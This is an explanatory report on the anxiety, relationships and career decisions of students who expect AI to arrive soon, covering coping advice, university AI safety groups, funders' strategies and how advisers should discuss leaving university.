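Feeling powerless can lead people to check constantly for new models and forecasts, because watching a danger feels safer than ignoring it. Greenberg compares this to a friend who is afraid of flying. The friend flies regularly, but he checks the weather obsessively and cancels if it looks doubtful. Flying never reduces his fear, because each time he learns that flying is safe if you check enough. Greenberg guesses that at least 97% of the time, an alarming article reminds readers of a danger they already knew about.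 He reads one news story a day, and suggests that people in AI choose a few trusted sources and ignore the rest. Students would probably miss little by doing this, since the forecasts that matter to their plans change only every few months.

Some survey respondents said their anxiety fell once they started working on the problem, even in a small way. A couple complained that the question about how hard the work had been on their mental health had no option for saying it had helped. Todd told Qureshi that he feels "a bit less stressed" when he has worked out what he can do and is doing his best.

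That is encouraging, but Todd and most of the respondents had found work in their fields. People who became more anxious because of the work may have left and not answered. A student who sends out twenty applications to feel less powerless, and hears nothing back, could feel worse. A small project they can finish, such as replicating a result or running a discussion, is a safer way to get the same relief.

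### Family and old friends

The Generator participant separates several judgements that people in the field often treat as one. A parent can believe that AI is dangerous and still think their child is crazy to drop out. An old friend can respect the work and find the person doing it more intense and harder to talk to. In these cases, more evidence about AI risk wouldn't settle the disagreement.

For others the disagreement is about the risk itself. The Canadian graduate who answered Jurković's account said that working directly on safety instead of finishing the degree would have been hard to explain to family who didn't believe in the danger, at least when the degree began. One of the psychotherapist's examples, a researcher called Chang, talked about alignment at his aunt's birthday party. His relatives were mildly curious, but he left feeling that they didn't get it.

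Conversations with parents about leaving university may be getting easier. *Parents confront a new fear* (Shammas, 2026), a CNN report from September, describes parents who worry that AI could end humanity before their children grow up. But parents who share this fear won't necessarily approve of their child leaving university, and might want them close to home.

Greenberg advises people to talk about their experience without arguing about the danger. Someone who says "I have to think about this all day and it frightens me" can get sympathy from a friend who thinks the danger is exaggerated. Rodriguez doubted that this would work with some of her friends and family, who she thought would just find her strange.

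People also fall out with friends who share their worries. Therapists told Rodriguez that some clients could no longer relate well to close friends after disagreeing over questions like whether superintelligence is two or twenty years away, or whether it is acceptable to work at a leading AI company. When the stakes seem so high, people can easily see a friend who disagrees as contributing to the catastrophe. Greenberg recommends asking about the friend's motives, which will usually turn out to be good.

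Old friends may also notice changes that newer friends can't, because they knew the student before. One of the Generator participant's colleagues was bothered to find that he had picked up the gestures and speech of people around him in AI safety, so closely that someone else could tell whom he had been copying. The participant planned a SPAR project for autumn 2026 to interview people in the field and, where possible, their families and friends about such changes. The participant said they would think the problem smaller if they found in the first ten interviews that relationships were mostly fine.

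Short timelines can also tempt people to live as if nothing after the next few years mattered. *AI: Practical Advice for the Worried*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, argues that this can be fun for a day or a month but not for years. It says that people who aren't ready for a normal future become stressed about being unprepared, and find it harder to relate to others and to admit a mistake. In *A defence of slowness at the end of the world*, the writer doesn't enjoy living as if there were no tomorrow, and finds that it "inspires anxiety, not motivation". The Canadian graduate divided their time between helping with alignment and enjoying whatever time was left, and took a course in Japanese for fun.

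### Groups that keep people steady

For some students, the group makes the subject bearable. In Jurković's first year at Harvard, few people on campus took AGI seriously, so those who did had hardly anyone to talk to. By the end he had a close circle of friends who all wanted AGI to go well, and they kept each other on track and helped each other get jobs. He calls spending time with people who see AGI as likely "uniquely sanity-preserving", and his main advice to students facing this alone is to find others and stick together.

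Jurković's friends largely got the jobs they wanted, but students who kept failing to find work might remember things differently. The Canadian graduate mostly regretted the time they spent on their university's AI club, whose members saw machine learning as a useful career skill rather than a threat.

His circle was much like the one that made it so hard for the Generator resident to switch off, since both were made up of friends who shared a cause and talked about it constantly. The difference may be that a Harvard student can spend an evening with people who have never heard of AI timelines, while the resident went home to more of the same conversation. A group can also make the rest of life feel lonelier by comparison. The workshop student felt alone after leaving the intense company of people who understood.

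### What organisers advise, and whether it works

The organisers' guide suggests that emotional support could become a group's most important function as AI advances. It advises leaders to take visible breaks, set clear boundaries, talk openly about how the subject affects them and share what helps them cope. It also suggests social events unrelated to AI and personal check-ins during meetings. Most of the ideas came from a three-day workshop for organisers, and no study has tested whether groups that follow them have happier members.

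Other coping advice has circulated for years. *Mental Health and the Alignment Problem*, last updated in April 2023, gathers resources for people facing existential risk. Much of this advice consists of individuals' accounts of what helped them.

Respondents to the 2026 survey reported what they had tried and what had helped most. Therapy, medication and talking to friends and family ranked highest among those who had tried them. This is weak evidence that they work, because people tend to seek help when they feel worst, and many would have improved anyway.

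A common therapy exercise for anxiety asks patients to weigh the evidence for and against their fear. Greenberg thinks this is unhelpful for people who have already weighed the evidence on AI and found it alarming. In another of the psychotherapist's cases, a woman called Bella became more anxious because her therapist treated her fear as irrational. Students looking for a therapist could ask at the start whether the therapist can treat their distress without first settling whether the danger is real.

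More help seems to be available than people seek. One directory for effective altruists lists about 80 providers of therapy and coaching, but a coach who has served that community for nearly five years reports only about a dozen inquiries from it outside conferences.

The best-supported advice comes from research on depression in general. In a treatment called behavioural activation, patients schedule activities they used to enjoy, predict how much they will enjoy each one, and record how it went. They usually enjoy the activities more than they predicted, which breaks the cycle of withdrawing and feeling worse. Greenberg calls behavioural activation one of the most effective treatments for depression, and patients can begin without first deciding whether humanity will survive. For a student who has stopped seeing friends because it seems pointless, seeing them anyway is a reasonable first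 step.

Rethink Wellbeing runs the only programme aimed at this community that gives a figure for its effect. In its free groups, peers guide one another through cognitive behavioural therapy, which works on unhelpful thoughts and habits. The organisation says that earlier participants, mostly from the wider effective altruism community, may have gained four to eight productive hours a week. That would be 10 to 20% of a 40-hour week, a very large effect, and it is the organisation's own estimate. Rethink Wellbeing hoped to start a new round in November 2026 with AI safety as one of its main priorities.

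## What should student groups and career advisers tell students?

Besides looking after members, organisers decide whom to recruit, what to teach, and what to say to students thinking of leaving university. Short timelines have changed many of these decisions since early 2025, and funders and careers advisers have changed their plans too.

### Recruiting to a deadline

The organisers' guide from early 2025, also published as *The Short Timelines Strategy for AI Safety University Groups*, started from Kokotajlo's forecast at the time, which gave a 50% chance that AI would be able to do 99% of remote jobs by the end of 2027. The writer argued that human safety researchers would be largely obsolete after that point, so there was a deadline for recruiting and training them.

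The writer therefore advised groups to favour people who could do useful work within two or three years, mostly graduate students with relevant skills. Organisers could invite these students to events and send them papers close to the students' own research. Groups should be selective about whom they train and prioritise small gatherings of people who know the subject over large events. Technically skilled students who couldn't contribute to technical safety within three years should consider AI governance, which has less research to catch up on. An easy way to try governance is to answer a government's request for public comment, since policy think tanks spend much of their time doing that.

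Organisers should also protect time for their own work. The writer noted that the most impactful careers to come out of these groups have often been those of the organisers, and advised anyone doing good research not to give it up to run more events. One former organiser commented that they regretted much of the time they spent starting a club at college, because it took time away from learning to do direct work, through which they later had much more impact.

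Even so, the writer wanted groups to plan for successors by recording passwords, roles and past mistakes, and by handing over responsibility gradually. Timelines might be longer than expected, and finding a successor is much easier than reviving a dead group.

The forecast behind the guide gave only a modest reason to favour graduate students over undergraduates. It put 62% of the probability after 2026 and 44% after 2028. Those were the chances of being ready in time for a graduate student who needed two years to become useful and an undergraduate who needed four. If only the chance of being in time counts, helping either student was equally worthwhile when the undergraduate took about 30% less of the organisers' effort.

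One reader doubted that undergraduates would need the extra two years, because people with little experience in AI safety had often produced some of the best work. The reader concluded that undergraduates would often look more promising than graduate students over a two-year window. The guide's writer found this encouraging, because undergraduates are easier to involve. But the reader gave no examples, and many people who contribute quickly to AI safety already know machine learning. An undergraduate who has trained models for two years may be closer to useful work than a doctoral student in an unrelated subject.

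### What the groups did next

Organisers at Georgia Tech reached similar conclusions. *Lessons from a year of university AI safety field building*, their account of 2024–25, describes an introductory course that drew more than 160 applications and ran in 16 groups of six to eight students. Fewer than a fifth of participants, at most about 25 students, became engaged members. The organisers planned to spend less time teaching new undergraduates, who would soon get those skills elsewhere, and more time assembling strong research teams. They said timelines were part of the reason. They also picked about a dozen members to answer two federal requests for comment on AI strategy, which let them work directly with public policy students and faculty for the first time.

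An organiser at the University of Chicago defended teaching beginners. The group there gives a first research project to promising first-years who would probably not get into SPAR. The organiser estimated that this saves a student about a year, but that getting a job at a good research organisation still takes at least three more years. This is too slow for the fastest forecasts, but the organiser thought university groups have much more leverage if AI takes five years or longer.

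The organiser also admitted to giving short timelines a much lower probability than most organisers do, and suspected that this made it easier to argue for planning further ahead. Three Chicago students had dropped out, and the organiser thought that students who are most serious about having an impact under short timelines tend to leave, while those who stay should plan for five years or more. That may be a fair description of the three who left, but a first-year who heard it from a group leader could conclude that staying enrolled shows a lack of commitment.

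Interest in AI safety doesn't always lead to a career in it. UBC AI Safety's *Lessons learned from starting an AI safety university group* describes strong interest but little action at the University of British Columbia. The university has over 60,000 students, and the group's founders knew of about seven former participants who were working in AI safety.

### The funders' change of mind

In July 2025 Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, closed its programme for university groups and passed the funding of most AI safety groups to Kairos, an organisation that trains and supports newcomers to the field. *Introducing the Pathfinder Fellowship* (Covarrubias and Topaz, 2025) announced the replacement, which pays for group expenses and pairs organisers with experienced mentors. Graduate students can also apply for a stipend.

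When Kairos started in 2024, it shared the guide writer's worry that early-career people would not become useful in time if timelines were short. It estimated that its best participants needed one to three years to become useful, and it considered redirecting much of its work. In 2026 it lowered that estimate to between five and nine months and decided to expand its support for university groups, with $50 million from Coefficient Giving over two years. Pathfinder has grown from 15 organisers a semester to more than 100.

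The new estimate covers only the people Kairos considers most promising, roughly the top 30% of Pathfinder organisers and the top 10% of SPAR participants. It is also based on how quickly people get full-time safety jobs, and someone can hold such a job for some time before doing useful work. The Chicago organiser's estimate of three years or more was for students who had never done research, so both estimates could be right.

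Kairos thinks the speed-up comes mainly from people feeling more urgency. Its examples include students dropping out to do direct work and people leaving well-paid jobs to retrain, which it calls "highly risky lateral moves". So part of the improvement that persuaded Kairos to invest more in students came from students taking bigger risks.

Kairos also pays for the AI Safety Seeding Initiative, which began in July 2026 to find students who could start new groups. Its founders say that only 37 of the top 100 American universities have a group. They acknowledge that the students best suited to starting one are often busy with other ambitious goals. They offer to do some of the organising, which might spare some founders the regret of the former organiser. They cite a 2023 survey in which people working on catastrophic risks named university groups as an influence on their careers more often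 than anything else. That survey covered people who had entered the field, so it can't show how many group members never entered it.

### 80,000 Hours changes course

The careers organisation 80,000 Hours announced in *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025) that it would concentrate on helping people make the arrival of AGI go well. It had ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016, but now it would publish very little on subjects unrelated to AGI. It would keep its old articles online and still list some other jobs. Its staff thought AGI by 2030 was plausible and wanted to help people influence the laws and norms around it before these became fixed. They acknowledged that they were "taking a bet" that might not pay off.

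One reader of 80,000 Hours' announcement objected that a careers service covering many causes, with 13 years of work and trust behind it, would be very hard to replace, and wanted the organisation to start a separate one for AGI under another name. A staff member replied that 80,000 Hours had considered a second website and might still build one, but that the main question was how to use its existing staff and website.

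Another forum user, untanglerfish, asked for a commitment to return to the old focus if short timelines proved wrong, for example if AI investment fell below a stated sum or models failed a stated benchmark by 2030. The staff had said they would look for signs that the strategy was going wrong but would need fairly strong reasons to change it. In its current strategy, 80,000 Hours (2026) says its priorities would change if it no longer thought AI was the most pressing problem, but it gives no test for deciding that.

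The advice for students is more cautious than the change of strategy suggests. In 80,000 Hours' *Why AGI could be here soon*, Todd argues that an explosion of technology driven by AGI before 2030 is likely enough to act on, but that people under 24 should typically focus more on career capital and people over 30 on using the skills they have. He suggests that students make one round of applications and, if nothing comes of it, spend one to three years building whichever useful skill they would be best at. He lists finishing college among the detours that can be worthwhile, and tells everyone to have a backup plan in case AGI takes much longer. In the May 2026 interview for 80,000 Hours, he told younger people to lean towards his slower scenarios.

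A student who reads only that AGI could arrive by 2030 could easily decide that a degree is a waste of time, which is not what Todd recommends for their age group. Todd also says that five years spent on AI most likely won't set readers back, since they can probably return to their previous path. This is reasonable for an engineer with a degree and some experience, but less reassuring for someone who left in second year, because they would be returning to their degree, and a university may hold a place for only two years.

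### Is it worth teaching students at all?

In a research note for Forethought, MacAskill and Taylor count outreach to high school and college students among the strategies that take a long time to produce results. They think it is much less valuable if AI research is fully automated by the end of 2027 than if that happens in 2035 or 2045. Even by Kairos's faster estimate of five to nine months to find a safety job, a promising student who joined in December 2026 would have only four to eight months of 2027 left.

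In his essay for Forethought, Ord lists training promising students in AI safety or governance among the long projects that can be very valuable, and he thinks the community probably underrates work that needs five or more years. He recalls meeting Allan Dafoe about ten years ago, when Dafoe was trying to found a field called AI governance and Ord didn't know what the phrase meant. The field now has hundreds of practitioners, and governments are keen to hire them. In the interview with Wiblin, Ord rejected blanket advice to work only on projects that produce results quickly.

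The two positions are compatible. MacAskill and Taylor compare the value of outreach in different futures and leave aside how likely each one is, while Ord considers the whole range. Suppose that teaching students is worth 1 unit if AI research is automated in 2027 and 10 if it happens later, while helping experienced professionals move into the field is worth 5 and 7. If p is the probability of automation in 2027, the two are equally good when

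p × 1 + (1 − p) × 10 = p × 5 + (1 − p) × 7

which gives p = 3/7, or about 43%. Below that, teaching students is better. If a group can find students who contribute within months, so that teaching them is worth 3 units even in the early case, the threshold rises to 60%. These values are invented, but someone who agrees with Kokotajlo that automation in 2027 is slightly more likely than not would fall between the two thresholds. For that person, the answer depends on which students the group can attract.

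This comparison is more useful to funders than to organisers. A student organiser can easily reach classmates but has little to offer a 40-year-old lawyer.

A group's choice of what to teach may matter as much as whom it teaches. A commenter on Ord's Forethought essay argued that the field works too much on solving alignment and too little on lengthening timelines, since alignment is less likely to be solved in time if AI comes soon. Todd thinks anyone can help build political support for a pause, and students can start on that without years of training. But the early 2025 guide warned that Open Philanthropy's grants didn't allow groups to lobby, and that campus activism could make AI safety look like a left-wing cause.

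### Advisers who also recruit

A university careers office is supposed to help students get what they want. 80,000 Hours wants to help people too, but it says openly that it also aims to move them into AI work and that, when its advisers can't see everyone, they favour the people through whom they expect to have the most impact. It also notes in its strategy that younger people tend to be more willing to change careers and do unusual things. That makes them good recruits, but some are willing partly because they have little experience of what they would be giving up.

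A wrong forecast can hurt students more than the organizations that advise them. If AGI is still far off in 2035, 80,000 Hours can rewrite its strategy and Kairos can fund something else, but a student who left university in 2026 will have spent years without a degree. Advice can also be good for the world and bad for most of the people who follow it. Suppose 20 students leave university. If one of them does work worth 50 units to the world and the other 19 each lose 1 unit, the total is 31 units better than if they had all stayed.

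The figures that advisers and funders publish mostly leave out those 19. 80,000 Hours' *Half-year update* for late 2025 reports about 181 new placements through its job board, 647 strong new leads for hiring managers, and a median satisfaction score of 8 out of 10 from employers. Kairos searched for participants who now hold full-time safety jobs and counted about 80 who had moved into them after its programmes. A count like this doesn't include people who left university and found nothing.

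Setting advisers a target for job placements can reward worse advice. Suppose one adviser encourages 20 students to leave university and five find jobs, while another encourages only the five best suited to leave and four find jobs. The first adviser looks more successful but has left 15 people without a job or a degree, while the second has left one.

Groups also learn little from placements about what happens later. The Generator participant who wrote about burnout pointed out that someone who leaves the field after six unhappy months still counts as a success. It is hard to show in an impact report that someone stayed effective for five years because they had a decent manager and a sustainable life. The participant thinks a field that deliberately encourages people to leave careers and move cities takes on some responsibility for what happens to them afterwards.

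Some people also doubt that every placement does good. One commenter on Kairos's announcement worried that training safety researchers could help AI companies move faster, either because better safety work lets them release stronger systems or because some trainees end up building them. Another organiser replied that Kairos screens for people who care about the outcome, and that safety has so few researchers that the training would be worthwhile even if one trainee went on to build stronger systems for each one who went into safety. The commenter was not satisfied, and wanted a serious programme that encourages people to leave jobs that are making things worse.

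### Why advisers speak up anyway

Students are adults who decide for themselves. Many already believe in short timelines before they talk to an adviser, and an organiser who refused to discuss leaving university would only send them to somebody with less experience. These are good reasons to discuss leaving, if the adviser has told students how likely they are to find a job. Kairos received 6,000 applications to SPAR in its latest round, up from 2,400 six months earlier, and expected to accept well over 500. Students who hear about the 80 placements but not the rejections lack information they need to make the decision.

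Saying nothing about short timelines can also mislead students. The staff member who defended the change at 80,000 Hours wrote that the website hadn't reflected the urgency they felt, and that declining to focus on AI risked failing to tell people faithfully what they believed. An adviser who thinks AI may transform the world within five years misleads a student by recommending a seven-year plan without mentioning that view. To be honest, advisers have to share both the forecast and how uncertain it is, because giving a single date can mislead students even when the adviser is sincere.

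### What careful advice would contain

If a second-year student with no job offer asks an organiser whether to leave university, the organiser could start with the forecast, saying which event it covers and giving a range of dates. In the comments on his Forethought essay, Ord suggested telling people that leading forecasters can't rule out transformative AI before 2030 and think it will probably arrive before 2040. This is easy to understand, but the second half overstates the agreement among forecasters. Erdil's median for full automation is 2040, and the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expects its milestone later still. Another commenter proposed giving the dates by which arrival is 25%, 50% and 75% likely. A third thought that three numbers would confuse most of their friends, but a student planning several years around the forecast can probably follow them.

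The organiser should then say where those dates came from and what they stand to gain. The Chicago organiser did this well, admitting that their timelines were unusually long and that the arguments that followed might be biased. An organiser with short timelines could say that they rely on METR for their dates, that Kairos pays for the group, and that the group looks better to its funder when members get safety jobs.

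The student also needs to hear the odds of getting a place, and to consider what they would do in the months without one. An organiser can raise most of this by asking "Drop out to do what?", as Jurković asks friends in *College life with short AGI timelines*. The conversation should also cover personal fit, as Lawsen's advice on PhDs did. The organiser could tell a second-year that even Todd, who thinks AGI before 2030 is likely enough to act on, advises most people of that age to build career capital.

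If the student still wants to leave university, the organiser can help them check the deadline for returning and suggest that they talk to someone with no stake in the field, such as a tutor or a former employer. A friend who left for AI safety and came back would be even better, because organisers mostly know people for whom leaving worked out.

Organisers can also keep in touch with everyone they advise. A group with 25 active members could ask each former member every year whether they work in the field, finished their degree and would make the same choice again. Kairos is building a shared database of people who have been through training programmes, partly to measure what those programmes achieve, and could ask them the same questions. Answers from people who never found a job would be the most useful to the next second-year student who asks for advice.
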